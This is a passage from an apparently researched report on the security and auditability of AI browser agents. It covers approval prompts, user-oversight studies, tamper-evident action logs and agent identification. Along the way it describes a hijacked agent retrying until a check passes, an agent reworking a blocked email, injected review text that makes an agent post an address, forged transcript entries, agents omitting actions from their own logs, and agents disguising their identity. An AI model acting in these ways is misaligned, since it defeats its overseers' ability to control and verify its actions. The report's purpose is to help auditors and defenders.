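### Which actions need the user's approval

Browser products either ask the user to approve the most serious actions or refuse to perform them. The table combines Parker's account with Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* and Anthropic's guides.

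| Action | Chrome's auto browse | What triggers it in Chrome | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | The user approves or takes over the last step | A model's judgement | Prohibited |
| Sending a message | Asks for confirmation | A model's judgement | In the default mode, a classifier decides whether to ask |
| Opening a banking or medical site | Asks first | A fixed list of sites | Asks before financial sites |
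| Signing in | Asks before using Google Password Manager | The request for a saved login | Asks before entering sensitive information |

Chrome also hands control to the user to accept terms of service or create an account. It aims to ask before submitting a form, scheduling an event or changing the user's data. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before purchases and messages, which is a weaker promise than the one about listed sites. The deterministic prompt won't appear for a bank that is missing from Google's list, and the model-judged prompt might not appear for a payment button labelled "Reserve my place". An examiner can test for the second failure with an imitation shop.

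Anthropic's safety guide lists entering sensitive data both as an action that needs confirmation and as one that is prohibited, so an examiner who tests Claude with a made-up identity number should check whether it asks for confirmation or refuses outright.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the agent asks for confirmation before high-impact actions and has a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise it on certain sites. In Atlas, now retired, the agent paused on financial sites until the user was watching, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. TechDefused's *Perplexity launches BrowseSafe benchmark for safer AI browsing* reports that Perplexity also requires confirmation for sensitive actions. Google's help page says its assistant Gemini Spark instead asks before every task that involves browsing. Code can easily trigger that prompt, but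 the prompt appears before the agent has read anything hostile, so the user can't yet know what might go wrong.

### How well people notice a bad action

When Willison proposed the dual-model pattern, he predicted that users asked to approve everything would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers suggests he was right. The testers worked on coding tasks with an agent that asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the research company running the study replaced one requested command with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands.

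Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. They worked in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic used the study to justify approving actions automatically. It is still the largest direct test of whether people catch a bad request among routine ones, and they refused so few that better motivation alone seems unlikely to solve the problem.

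Better approval prompts help. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge an agent's requests involving email, documents and purchases. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
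| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance. Half the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than ordinary users do. People would probably approve a larger share of unsafe requests if such requests were rare.

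Reducing the number of prompts doesn't necessarily improve people's decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked about all 18 actions allowed 40.3 per cent of the unrequested ones. In another group, where a model let eight harmless actions through without asking, people allowed 46.1 per cent of the unrequested ones.

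A third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved 66.8 per cent of the unrequested actions that reached them. This comparison is less certain, because Yan first assigned people to the groups at random but later added participants only to this one. Some people may also have welcomed the extra help. But all three groups felt about equally in control, so an auditor can't rely on users' impressions. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found something similar among 36 people working with a coding agent, who were often highly confident even when they missed hidden defects.

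Supervising a browser agent can also have benefits. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), each participant did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on eight others, using websites with manipulative designs. According to Hossain and colleagues, supervising an agent helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and increased their mental load.

### Why most warnings can be false

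Even an accurate check produces mostly false warnings when attacks are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is hostile, and a check catches 90 per cent of hostile actions while flagging 2 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are hostile, and the check catches 90 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless actions. The share of warnings that are real is

90 / (90 + 1,998) ≈ 4.3 per cent.

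A user whose agent takes 50 actions a day would see about one warning a day, and about one every three weeks would be real. After dismissing 20 false warnings in a row, the user would reasonably assume the next one is false too.

Catching more attacks hardly raises the share of warnings that are real, which is only 4.7 per cent even with a detection rate of 99 per cent. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.4 per cent, the rate Anthropic measured for Claude Code, raises the share to 18 per cent. For half the warnings to be real, the check could flag only about one harmless action in 1,100.

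The user's decision then matters as much as the check. Of the 90 hostile actions that the check had caught, users would stop about 12 if they refused bad requests as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, and about 68 if they did as well as the volunteers who saw a statement of the consequence. Those studies used different tasks, so the numbers only illustrate how much protection is lost when users ignore warnings.

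Users may also turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the agent acted on automatic approval. In another category of 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

### Fewer prompts in better places

A check with many false alarms does less harm if it doesn't interrupt the user. Chrome's critic and Anthropic's action classifier both send the agent back to find another way, so a false alarm usually leads only to a retry. But a hijacked agent can also keep trying until some version of its action passes. Claude Code therefore goes back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

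The products can then ask for approval only before actions with serious consequences. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends explicitly choosing a form of oversight for each of five kinds of action: transferring money, deleting things, handling credentials, changing permissions and sending messages to outsiders. Code should trigger these prompts wherever it can. On a website with a sitemap like CELLMATE's, the browser could ask for approval whenever a request matches PlaceOrder, regardless of the button's label.

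An approval prompt should show the exact recipient or amount, the user's original instruction and the source of any data that will leave the browser. The browser should apply the approval only to those details and ask again if the page changes them. It also has to confirm that a person clicked the approval button, because browser extensions have forged such clicks.

People may think harder about a whole plan than about single steps. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of its individual requests. Users probably reject some plans because they disagree with how the work would be done, so the figures don't show that people notice attacks in plans.

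For the supermarket task, Chrome could let the agent fill the basket without interruption and then show the items, the total and the delivery address before payment. A user who reads that screen can catch both the expensive olive oil and the changed address. But if a hostile review contains instructions to post the user's home address as a product question, the agent could do so before that screen appears, so the browser also has to ask the user before the agent posts anything in public.

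## Recording what the agent did so that it can be checked

Suppose a user finds a $62 charge from an online shop and doesn't remember placing the order. An agent had access to the account that week. To find out whether the agent placed the order, and whether anyone approved it, the user needs an action log that the software saved at the time.

Asking the agent what it did is a poor substitute for a record, because it may no longer have the conversation and may describe its own behaviour wrongly. Repeating the task may not help either, because the agent may do something different the second time. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied what OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can control a browser, leaves on a computer's disk, and they point out that identical requests need not leave identical traces.

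### What Chrome shows its users

Berschadski says the work log in Chrome's auto browse contains the agent's "exact logic", but doesn't say whether Chrome keeps the log after the user closes the tab.

The browsing history lasts longer. Chrome tags pages the agent visited in the background, so the user can tell them from pages they opened themselves. In *Chrome’s AI history search splits your activity from Gemini "Auto Browse"*, Venkat describes a separate "Auto browse" section in Chrome's history search. Google is also testing a filter called "Who browsed", which shows either the user's visits or Gemini's. In *Google Chrome is working on 3 new filters*, Oberoi (2026) reported on 23 November that the filter had appeared in two test versions of Chrome, but it did not work on Oberoi's own devices even with the experimental settings turned on.

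These views list pages, so they can show that the agent visited a checkout page but not whether it placed an order there. A more useful feature appeared in testing in August. *Google is adding a dedicated Chrome history tab* (Cubbins, 2026) describes a new Gemini tab that would log actions such as file downloads and password fills. A user who suspected a hijacking could then see which passwords the agent had used and where to start withdrawing its access.

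Even with that tab, browsing history is weak evidence, because Chrome's history page normally covers only the last 90 days and anyone using the profile can delete entries.

### What a company can export

A company investigating an employee's agent needs a copy of the log outside that employee's browser. Vendors of business AI products usually let administrators export some kind of log, but they designed many of these logs for chats. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation, the audit log for its Copilot assistants recorded the user, the time, the application and references to the files Copilot had used, but not the text of the prompt or the answer. Microsoft kept the records for 180 days under its standard plan.

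Some vendors have released agents to businesses before including the agents' activity in compliance or audit logs. When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, its guidance for businesses said that the browser did not send data to OpenAI's compliance logs. In early 2026, Anthropic similarly warned that activity from Cowork, the agent in its desktop application, was missing from audit logs and data exports. Vendors can close such gaps at any time, so old documentation is a poor guide to the current product. Berschadski's post promises business customers more visibility into agents but doesn't describe an export of the agent's individual actions.

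An administrator can test any of these products, including Comet and Edge, with one afternoon's work:

1. Set up an imitation shop whose server records every request.
2. Give the agent a task with a known list of actions. Include an order that needs approval and one that a rule should block.
3. Export the vendor's log and match it against the server's record, entry by entry.
4. Delete the conversation as an ordinary user would, then export the log again.

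The last step shows whether an employee, or an attacker in the employee's account, can erase the evidence. The administrator should also note how long an action takes to appear in the export, because a log that arrives a day late is little help in stopping an attack.

### Five conditions for a record that can settle a question

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) set out what such a log has to contain, starting from the verdict an auditor wants to reach. That verdict has five parts: the action, the circumstances, whether the action complied with a stated rule, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence. Each part depends on a different condition, and a log can meet four of these conditions and fail the fifth.

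| Condition | Auditor's question | A shopping log that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions are recoverable | What happened? | Shows a click but not which item the agent clicked |
| Context is covered | In what circumstances? | Omits an earlier order that a check had blocked |
| Rules are checkable | Did the action comply? | Omits the price |
| Responsibility is traceable | Who caused it? | Names the agent but not who started the task |
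| Evidence is protected | Can the auditor trust the record? | Sits in a file that anyone can edit |

Context is easy to leave out of a log because the record of the final action can look complete without it. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent tries to send an email and a policy check blocks it. The agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the second version. A log with only the sent email and its approval would not show that the agent had been working around a check.

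A gap in the context is also ambiguous. If a log contains no approval, nobody may have approved the action, or the software may not have recorded approvals. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase could resolve this. An entry reading "approval not required under rule 4" is much better evidence than a missing entry.

An agent's action often involves several programs. A user may send a task from a phone to a desktop application, which passes it to a browser extension, which clicks a button on a website. Many logs record only the click. The attacks on Claude's extension show why the earlier steps matter, since another extension could start a task or click an approval button in the user's name. If the log entry were only "approved by user", the action would then be attributed to the wrong party.

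The researchers turn the five conditions into questions for vendors, add a sixth question about what happens when the logs are missing, and call the result an Auditability Card. A company could attach the card to a purchase contract, since a vendor that can't say which actions its product logs probably hasn't designed it for audits.

### A shopping task with ten actions

Nian and colleagues also define measures for each condition. For the first condition, coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that the log holds for those actions.

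Suppose a user asks an agent to buy printer paper and pens for under $50. The task takes ten relevant actions, from opening the shop to placing the order. For each action the auditor needs five fields: the time, the website, the kind of action, the item or button, and the basket total. The log contains eight of the ten actions. Each of the eight has every field except the basket total. Then

coverage = 8 / 10 = 80 per cent

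fidelity = 4 / 5 = 80 per cent.

The auditor has 8 × 4 = 32 of the 50 fields needed, or 64 per cent, although both scores look respectable. Fidelity leaves out the two missing actions.

An auditor can't tell from the log whether the agent obeyed or broke the rule "spend under $50", because no entry has a price. Nian and colleagues treat this as a third verdict, undecidable, and prove that it applies whenever a field that a rule requires is missing from every entry that could have supplied it. Logging the other two actions in the same format would raise coverage to 100 per cent without changing the verdict. Software that enforces a spending limit has to read the total anyway, so it can record it with almost no extra work.

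Suppose the software does add totals to the eight entries. If one of them is an order for $62, the agent broke the rule, whatever the two missing actions were. If the only order in the log is for $42, the auditor still can't conclude that the agent complied, because one of the missing actions could be a second order. To prove compliance, the auditor needs a log that is known to be complete.

### Protecting the record

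Anyone who wants to hide an action may try to change the log afterwards. Nian and colleagues rank protection against this in four levels:

- **Level 0, none.** Someone can change an entry without leaving a sign.
- **Level 1, append-only.** The system accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone delete or reorder old ones.
- **Level 2, hash-chained.** Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. Editing an old entry breaks the link to the next.
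- **Level 3, signed.** The recorder also signs the entries with a secret key, so an outsider can check them without trusting the system that stores them.

Someone who controls an entire hash-chained log can edit an entry and recalculate every later hash, and the new chain will look valid. The edit can be detected only if someone else holds a recent hash from the original chain. A company could send one to its auditor every hour.

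In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) publish these hashes on a blockchain so that two companies in a dispute don't have to agree on whom to trust. In their tests, mostly on artificial data, the full system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry. Recording added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action, and publishing the hashes cost $2.30 per 100,000 actions. An agent that takes 50 actions a day would need about 9 megabytes of extra storage a year. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that hash chains and storage that nobody can overwrite are enough for a company's internal audits. Most companies with a browser agent need the records only for such audits, so they don't need a blockchain.

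Checking each action before it runs takes longer than recording it. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a tool from members of the same group, which sits between a model and its tools. It intercepts each call, compares it with a set of rules, allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed, hash-chained log entry. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, this process added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99 per cent of calls. A model often takes 1 to 30 seconds to choose an action, so a user would not notice the delay. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks the researchers chose and raised a false alarm on 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls.

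Overhead is therefore a weak reason to leave out a protected log. However, the researchers measured their own tool, and they tested it on calls with a clear meaning, such as database queries and file reads. A browser agent's call may be only "click element 39". A signed record of that click would be authentic, but it wouldn't show the auditor that the click had placed an order. The recorder would also need the request that the click produced and a way to interpret it, such as CELLMATE's sitemap.

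Today's agents appear to be nearer the bottom of the scale. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared coding agents with operating systems and listed tamper-proof audit among the missing protections. They also added a forged entry to the saved transcripts of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and all three accepted it as a message from the user when the sessions were resumed. The study excluded browser agents, but an examiner can try the same test on any product that saves its conversations on the user's computer.

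Protection also has to start before the incident. If a company signs its logs in June, the signature shows that nobody has changed them since June, but someone could have edited the March entries before then.

### Why an agent's log cannot prove that it is complete

Signatures and hash chains protect the entries in a log, but they can't reveal an action that the software never recorded. Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (October 2026) illustrates this with an invented case.

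A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent, the server that issues approvals, and the mail gateway that every outgoing email passes through each keep a log. For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient and the attachment, so an auditor can confirm that a person approved it. For another, the agent's log shows that the user clicked to confirm in the chat window, but the server has no record of an approval. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim.

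The agent's log is signed, and every signature is valid. It lists three emails with attachments, while the gateway has a record of four.

Zhao uses two versions of the same month to explain why a better signature would not help. In the first, the agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the second, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both versions, and its signatures are valid. An auditor who reads only that log has to give the same answer each time. "The claim is true" would be wrong in the second version, so the only safe answer is that the log is not enough to decide.

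A small experiment in another 2026 paper, *Hearsay*, fits this argument. As Zhao reports it, researchers made 28 changes to an agent's log by removing entries or inserting false ones. A hash chain that the agent's own software maintained flagged none of the changes, while a log kept outside that software flagged all of them.

The auditor therefore needs a second record, from a system that the agent can't control or avoid. For a browser on a company's computer, a web proxy can keep this record if the computer has no other route to the internet. The record will show the requests that reached the shop even if the agent's log leaves them out. This won't work for an agent whose browser runs on the vendor's servers.

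Approvals need a second record too. A draft standard for agent identity, which Zhao cites, states that confirmations in an agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Most approval prompts in browser products are of this kind. A bank has better evidence when it asks a customer to confirm a payment in the bank's own app, because its server stores the approval with the amount and payee. Neither kind of record shows whether the customer read the screen before agreeing.

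Zhao recommends fixing the terms of a claim before anyone looks at the logs. "Every action is logged" is too vague to test. A company could instead claim that in November its agents, using version 3 of its purchasing rules, placed only orders under $50. It would name the shops' order lists and its own approval server as the evidence, and say what would count as a violation. One order for $62 would disprove the claim, and a missing order list would leave it undecided.

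Zhao's proofs assume that the independent systems record accurately and that the agent may leave out actions but never invents them. A real investigation has to check both assumptions. Nobody has yet tested the method on real incidents, and Zhao proposes testing it by planting known violations and deleting some of the records.

### The website's own log

For most people, the easiest second record is the one on the website. The shop stores each order's time, contents and price, and neither the agent nor its vendor can quietly change them. In the ten-action example, the shop's order history would supply the missing total and show whether there was a second order.

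The shop usually can't show whether the user or the agent placed the order. An agent in the user's browser sends the user's cookies, so the shop's server receives what looks like a request from the user. Similarly, the auditor can't attribute Zhao's fourth email to the agent, because the gateway shows only which account sent it, and a person may have used that account too.

A user can solve this today by giving the agent its own account, which can also limit the damage from a hijacking. Every order in that account then comes from the agent, unless someone else has used the login. A company can also run the agent in a separate profile that connects through its own proxy.

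The more general solution is for agents to identify themselves. Browsers already send a label with each request that names the browser and its version, but any program can copy the label. Web Bot Auth, a proposal that engineers are developing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), one of the internet's main standards bodies, replaces this with a signature:

1. The company that runs the agent creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website.
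2. The agent signs each request with the private key. The signature covers the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time, so nobody can copy it and use it on another site or much later.
3. The site, or a company that filters traffic for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

A shop that stored the result of checking the agent's signature with each order could later separate the agent's orders from the user's. The signature would identify the company behind the agent, but it wouldn't show whether the user approved the order.

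Adoption began with agents that run on vendors' servers. In 2025 OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signed its requests in this way, and Amazon's cloud division offered signing to developers who rent its remote browsers. Cloudflare and Akamai, which filter traffic for many large websites, could check the signatures.

Signing requests is harder for agents that run in the user's own browser. If the vendor put its private key in every copy of the browser, someone would soon extract it and sign their own requests. The vendor could issue a separate key to each installation or sign requests on its servers, but the browser would still have to identify which requests came from the agent. When the agent clicks a button, the page's own scripts may send a dozen more requests.

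Until most agents sign their orders, a missing signature proves very little. An unsigned order could come from a person, an agent whose vendor hasn't adopted the system, or an agent trying to pass as a person.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon and Perplexity have been arguing in court about an agent that, according to Amazon, did not identify itself. The agent is the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which shops on Amazon in customers' password-protected accounts at their request. According to a summary by the law firm Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon accused Perplexity of violating Amazon's terms of service, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which prohibits unauthorised access to protected computers, and a similar Californian law.

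Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause agentic shopping, and that Perplexity later resumed it by disguising its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Engadget dates the lawsuit to March 2026. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity* gives November 2025, which is more plausible because a court had already ruled by early March.

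On 9 March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The order required Perplexity to stop using the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and to destroy its copies of Amazon's data. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

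On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. Its central holding, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), was that on the facts presented the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" the website under the CFAA. Amazon was therefore unlikely to show that Perplexity had broken the law. The judges also found that the other considerations, such as the public interest, favoured Perplexity. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), this was the first federal appeals court to rule on how the CFAA applies to AI agents.

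The court limited its ruling to the evidence so far and left open whether agents' makers could be liable under other laws. Amazon said it disagreed and was considering its next steps. The case continues.

The two courts disagreed about whose permission counts, but resolving that does little for someone investigating a charge. A court may treat the customer as the person who accessed the shop, but the customer still wants to know whether they or the software pressed the button, and the August ruling didn't give shops a way to find out. Vendors also have a commercial reason to keep their agents unidentified, because a shop that can recognise an agent can block it. If the shop's terms allow an agent to have its own account, that account would leave clearer evidence than either ruling requires.

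### The privacy cost

A complete log of an agent's work also records private information about its user, which makes it useful to thieves as well as investigators. OpenClaw's session transcripts are the richest evidence that Gruber and Hilgert found, because they contain the full conversations, the model's reasoning and every tool call. The same folder holds login credentials and the pictures and voice notes that the user has sent to the assistant.

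A log that saved every screenshot a browser agent took would collect medical results, bank balances and messages from people who never agreed to use an agent. If the agent runs in an employee's everyday profile, the employer may collect the employee's private browsing too. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed logs can conflict with laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. They suggest redaction and selective recording but haven't shown how much an organisation can remove before the log stops being useful.

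Much of the sensitive material isn't needed for an audit. An auditor can check a spending limit from the total, without a screenshot of the page. To investigate a login, the auditor only needs to know that the agent filled in a password on a certain site at a certain time. The log should never contain the password. It can also leave out the model's reasoning, as Agent Flight Recorder does. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that reasoning varies between models and versions, and that some vendors may forbid customers from logging it.

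The same system encrypts contents that an investigation might need, using a separate key for each entry. An auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand gets three keys and can't read the other entries, but can still use the hashes to check that nobody has altered them. This protects the user only while the holder of the master key cooperates in limiting access. A court could order the holder to hand over a key that opens many entries at once. Some details, including the time and the name of the tool, also stay readable without a key.

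Hashes can leak short facts as well. Someone who knows everything in an entry except the price can hash the entry with each plausible price until one matches. Adding a random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

A week is too short a time to keep the log, because a user may not notice a charge until the next card statement arrives. Keeping screenshots for a year, however, is hard to justify. A sensible arrangement is to keep the short log entries for several months and delete any saved page contents after a few weeks, unless someone has opened an investigation.

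### What a useful entry contains

Official requirements don't yet guarantee such an entry. The EU's AI Act will require automatic logging for high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 for some uses and 2 August 2028 for certain products. A shopping agent may not count as high-risk, and as Zhao notes, the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a claim. The draft identity standard lists seven minimum fields for an agent's log, including the requested action, but doesn't require details such as an email's recipient. A log that met this minimum could include an order the agent placed but omit the price.

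The table below adapts the eight fields in Agent Flight Recorder to a browser, using the $62 order as an example. It adds the website and account, a sequence number, and an order number that the shop also has.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Sequence number and time | Action 9, 14:02:11 |
| Task and where it came from | "Buy paper and pens for under $50", typed by the user in the side panel |
| Website and account | shop.example, the user's own account |
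| Proposed action | Place order, three items, $62, home address |
| Source of the details | Total from the checkout page, address from the shop's saved profile |
| Checks | Spending limit, version 3: over the limit, ask the user |
| Approval | Mouse click at 14:02:05 on a prompt showing $62 |
| What the browser sent | The order request to shop.example |
| Result | Order 1187 confirmed |
| Software | Versions of the browser, the extension and the model |
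| Protection | Hash of the previous entry, and a signature |

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues searched both structured entries and plain text for events such as actions that a guardrail had evaluated. Every result from the structured search was relevant, compared with about one in 77 in one text search and one in 13 in another.

The approval field should record how the browser ruled out a forged click. If the delivery address had come from malicious text in a product review, the source field would point the investigator to that review. The log should store a hash of the review or a short reference to it rather than the full text, particularly if a language model will later help search the log, since the model could follow instructions in the review.

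From this entry, the user could see that the agent had gone over the limit, that the browser had prompted for approval, and that someone at the computer had apparently given it. They could look up order 1187 in the shop's order history and compare the total, the items and the time. If the history also contained an order 1188 that was missing from the log, the user would know that the log was incomplete and would have to find out whether the agent or a person had placed that order.

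## Why the controls came later than the features

Vendors put agents into people's browsers first and are still adding many of the tools for examining and confining them, although some controls did arrive on time. Technical difficulty doesn't explain why so many agents keep no record of the price when they place an order, since software that can place an order can also record its price.

### Releases and controls by date

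Comet was the earliest of the four main products. SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity introduces Comet browser with AI-powered automation tools* (2025) reported its introduction on 9 July 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Perplexity Debuts AI Browser on Mobile, Extending Google Rivalry* (2025) reported that access was limited until October. Google's auto browse came last, on 28 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google lets the browser take control with major updates to Gemini* (2026).

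The press gives two dates for auto browse on Android phones. Dsilva (2026) announced the release for Google on 18 August in *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android*. McNeal gives the date as May 2026, but Android Central's *Gemini's auto-browse in Chrome is finally here for Android* explains that Google announced only the plan that month.

| Date | Release | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2025 | Comet, limited access | |
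| 26 August 2025 | Claude for Chrome, pilot with 1,000 users | Permissions for each site, and confirmations |
| September 2025 | | Administrator switches for the Gemini assistant in Chrome |
| October 2025 | Comet, broad release | |
| 21 October 2025 | ChatGPT Atlas | Logged-out mode, and pauses on financial sites |
| 8 December 2025 | | Google's security design for Chrome's agent |
| 28 January 2026 | Auto browse on computers, US | Confirmation before purchases and social media posts |
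| 10 February 2026 | | WebMCP preview for selected developers |
| April 2026 | Auto browse for eligible US business users | Administrator policy for auto browse, promised for this launch |
| 19 May 2026 | | WebMCP public trial announced |
| 4 August 2026 | | Google describes tags on the agent's visits in Chrome's history |
| 18 August 2026 | Auto browse on Android, US | |
| August 2026 | Claude in Chrome, general release | |
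| November 2026 | | Proposal for agent permissions in WebDriver BiDi |
| 3 December 2026 | Auto browse on the cheaper AI Plus plan, US and India | |

Google published its security design 51 days before it released auto browse. It also told administrators about the switches for its Gemini assistant in September (Google, 2025), before it began rolling the assistant out to business customers on 2 October (Google, 2025). The assistant was on by default, so the switches protected only companies whose administrators had read the notice.

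Chrome's history tags may have arrived up to 188 days after auto browse. Berschadski described them 188 days after auto browse was released, but he doesn't say when they first appeared.

The delay is clearer for programs that operate the browser from outside. Google let coding agents attach to a user's live Chrome session in December 2025, and its engineers proposed restricted sessions about eleven months later. Google hasn't decided whether to include them in Chrome, so the delay continues.

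Each of these comparisons covers a single company because a control in one browser doesn't protect people who use another. Google's December design didn't protect Comet's users, who had had an agent since July. Perplexity later added a visible record of Comet's actions and let users choose whether it could browse, according to an undated ICAI notice, *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*.

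### Competition between vendors

The four products appeared within 203 days. *AI startups believe Google’s Chrome is vulnerable to a new wave* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), published the week Comet launched, described start-ups entering the browser business as a threat to one of Google's biggest businesses. Reuters' *OpenAI launches AI browser Atlas* (2025) presented Atlas as an attempt to reduce Chrome's dominance of the market and noted that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, were down 2.6 per cent that afternoon. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* called browser-using AI "inevitable" and gave the arrival of other agents as a reason for urgency.

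Competition probably explains why the releases came so close together, but it explains the missing controls less well. Google had the most users to lose, yet it released its agent last and published its security design first. The evidence is also circumstantial, because none of these reports shows a vendor dropping a control to save time.

Competition can also remove controls that already exist. Atlas had a switch in the address bar that hid a site from ChatGPT, and OpenAI promised in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that the agent could not run code in the browser, download files or install extensions. OpenAI closed Atlas 292 days after launch, while cutting side projects to compete with Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026). OpenAI planned to give users about 30 days to leave, so a company that had spent months examining Atlas would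 have only that long to examine its replacement.

### Dependence on websites and standards bodies

Some controls work only if websites cooperate, and no vendor can force them to. WebMCP works only on sites whose developers write tools for it, and a spending limit like CELLMATE's needs a sitemap from each shop. PPC Land found that Google's announcement of the first WebMCP preview gave no guidance on how agents should prove their identity or which permissions a site should give them. The public trial followed 98 days later, and the objections from Safari's developers and the W3C's reviewers are still unresolved.

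One of Chrome's defences against stolen logins works only on websites that adopt it. Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) describe Device Bound Session Credentials, which tie a login to one device so that a thief can't easily use a copied cookie elsewhere. Chrome began offering them on Windows in version 145 and on Macs in version 147.

There is also no agreed standard for how an agent should behave on someone else's site. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documents of 30 widely used agents. Only seven published stable details by which a website could recognise them, and six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome traffic. Websites have long used a robots.txt file, designed for search crawlers, to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid, but agents that act for a user often ignore it.

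Slow institutions can't explain the lack of controls that a vendor can add alone. Google didn't need anyone's agreement to tag pages in its own history view, and a vendor can export a log without the W3C's approval. Slow institutions also don't explain the timing of the permission proposal, since a standards body can't delay a proposal before someone submits it.

### Closed products

In the index, 23 of the 30 agents are entirely closed at the product level. Two of the five browser agents, from Alibaba and ByteDance, have open-source frameworks, while Atlas, Comet and Opera Neon do not.

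Outsiders can learn a great deal without the source code. Roesner and Kohlbrenner did so with a few web pages, and Vekaria and colleagues did so with a proxy. But outsiders can't easily separately test an internal safeguard such as Chrome's User Alignment Critic, so secrecy helps explain why independent figures for such safeguards are scarce.

Closed code doesn't explain why the safeguards themselves are late, because a vendor can inspect its own product. Open code doesn't guarantee protection either, as the leaks from the open-source BrowserOS showed.

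### Loss of usefulness

In *The new era of browsing*, Tabriz introduced Google's auto browse and reported that testers had used it to collect tax documents, check whether their bills were paid, file expense reports and manage subscriptions. Nearly all of these tasks need a logged-in account. A browser profile with no logins would be much safer, but it would make the product useless for those tasks.

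Parker acknowledged this tension, writing that it was hard to get the balance right before seeing how users' tasks interacted with the guardrails, and that Google would adjust its limits to reduce "unnecessary friction". He gave this as context for starting with the simpler version of Agent Origin Sets. Stricter designs can also have drawbacks, as the screen-based version of CaMeL showed.

The best-supported explanation for loose limits on websites and actions is that tighter limits make an agent less useful. A vendor gave this reason at the time, and experiments support it. Vendors do accept some loss of usefulness, however. Anthropic's pilot blocked financial sites completely, and OpenAI did not let the agent in Atlas download files. Vendors seem willing to remove a few dangerous abilities but reluctant to remove the access to logged-in accounts that makes an agent worth having.

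The explanation works poorly for logs, because recording an action doesn't stop the agent from taking it.

### Weak duties to disclose

A vendor might also delay a control because the vendor loses little without it. If an agent buys the wrong thing, the user has to notice and correct the mistake. Google's help page calls auto browse experimental, asks users to use it carefully, and tells them that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task. OpenAI's launch post for Atlas similarly advised users to weigh the trade-offs and monitor the agent.

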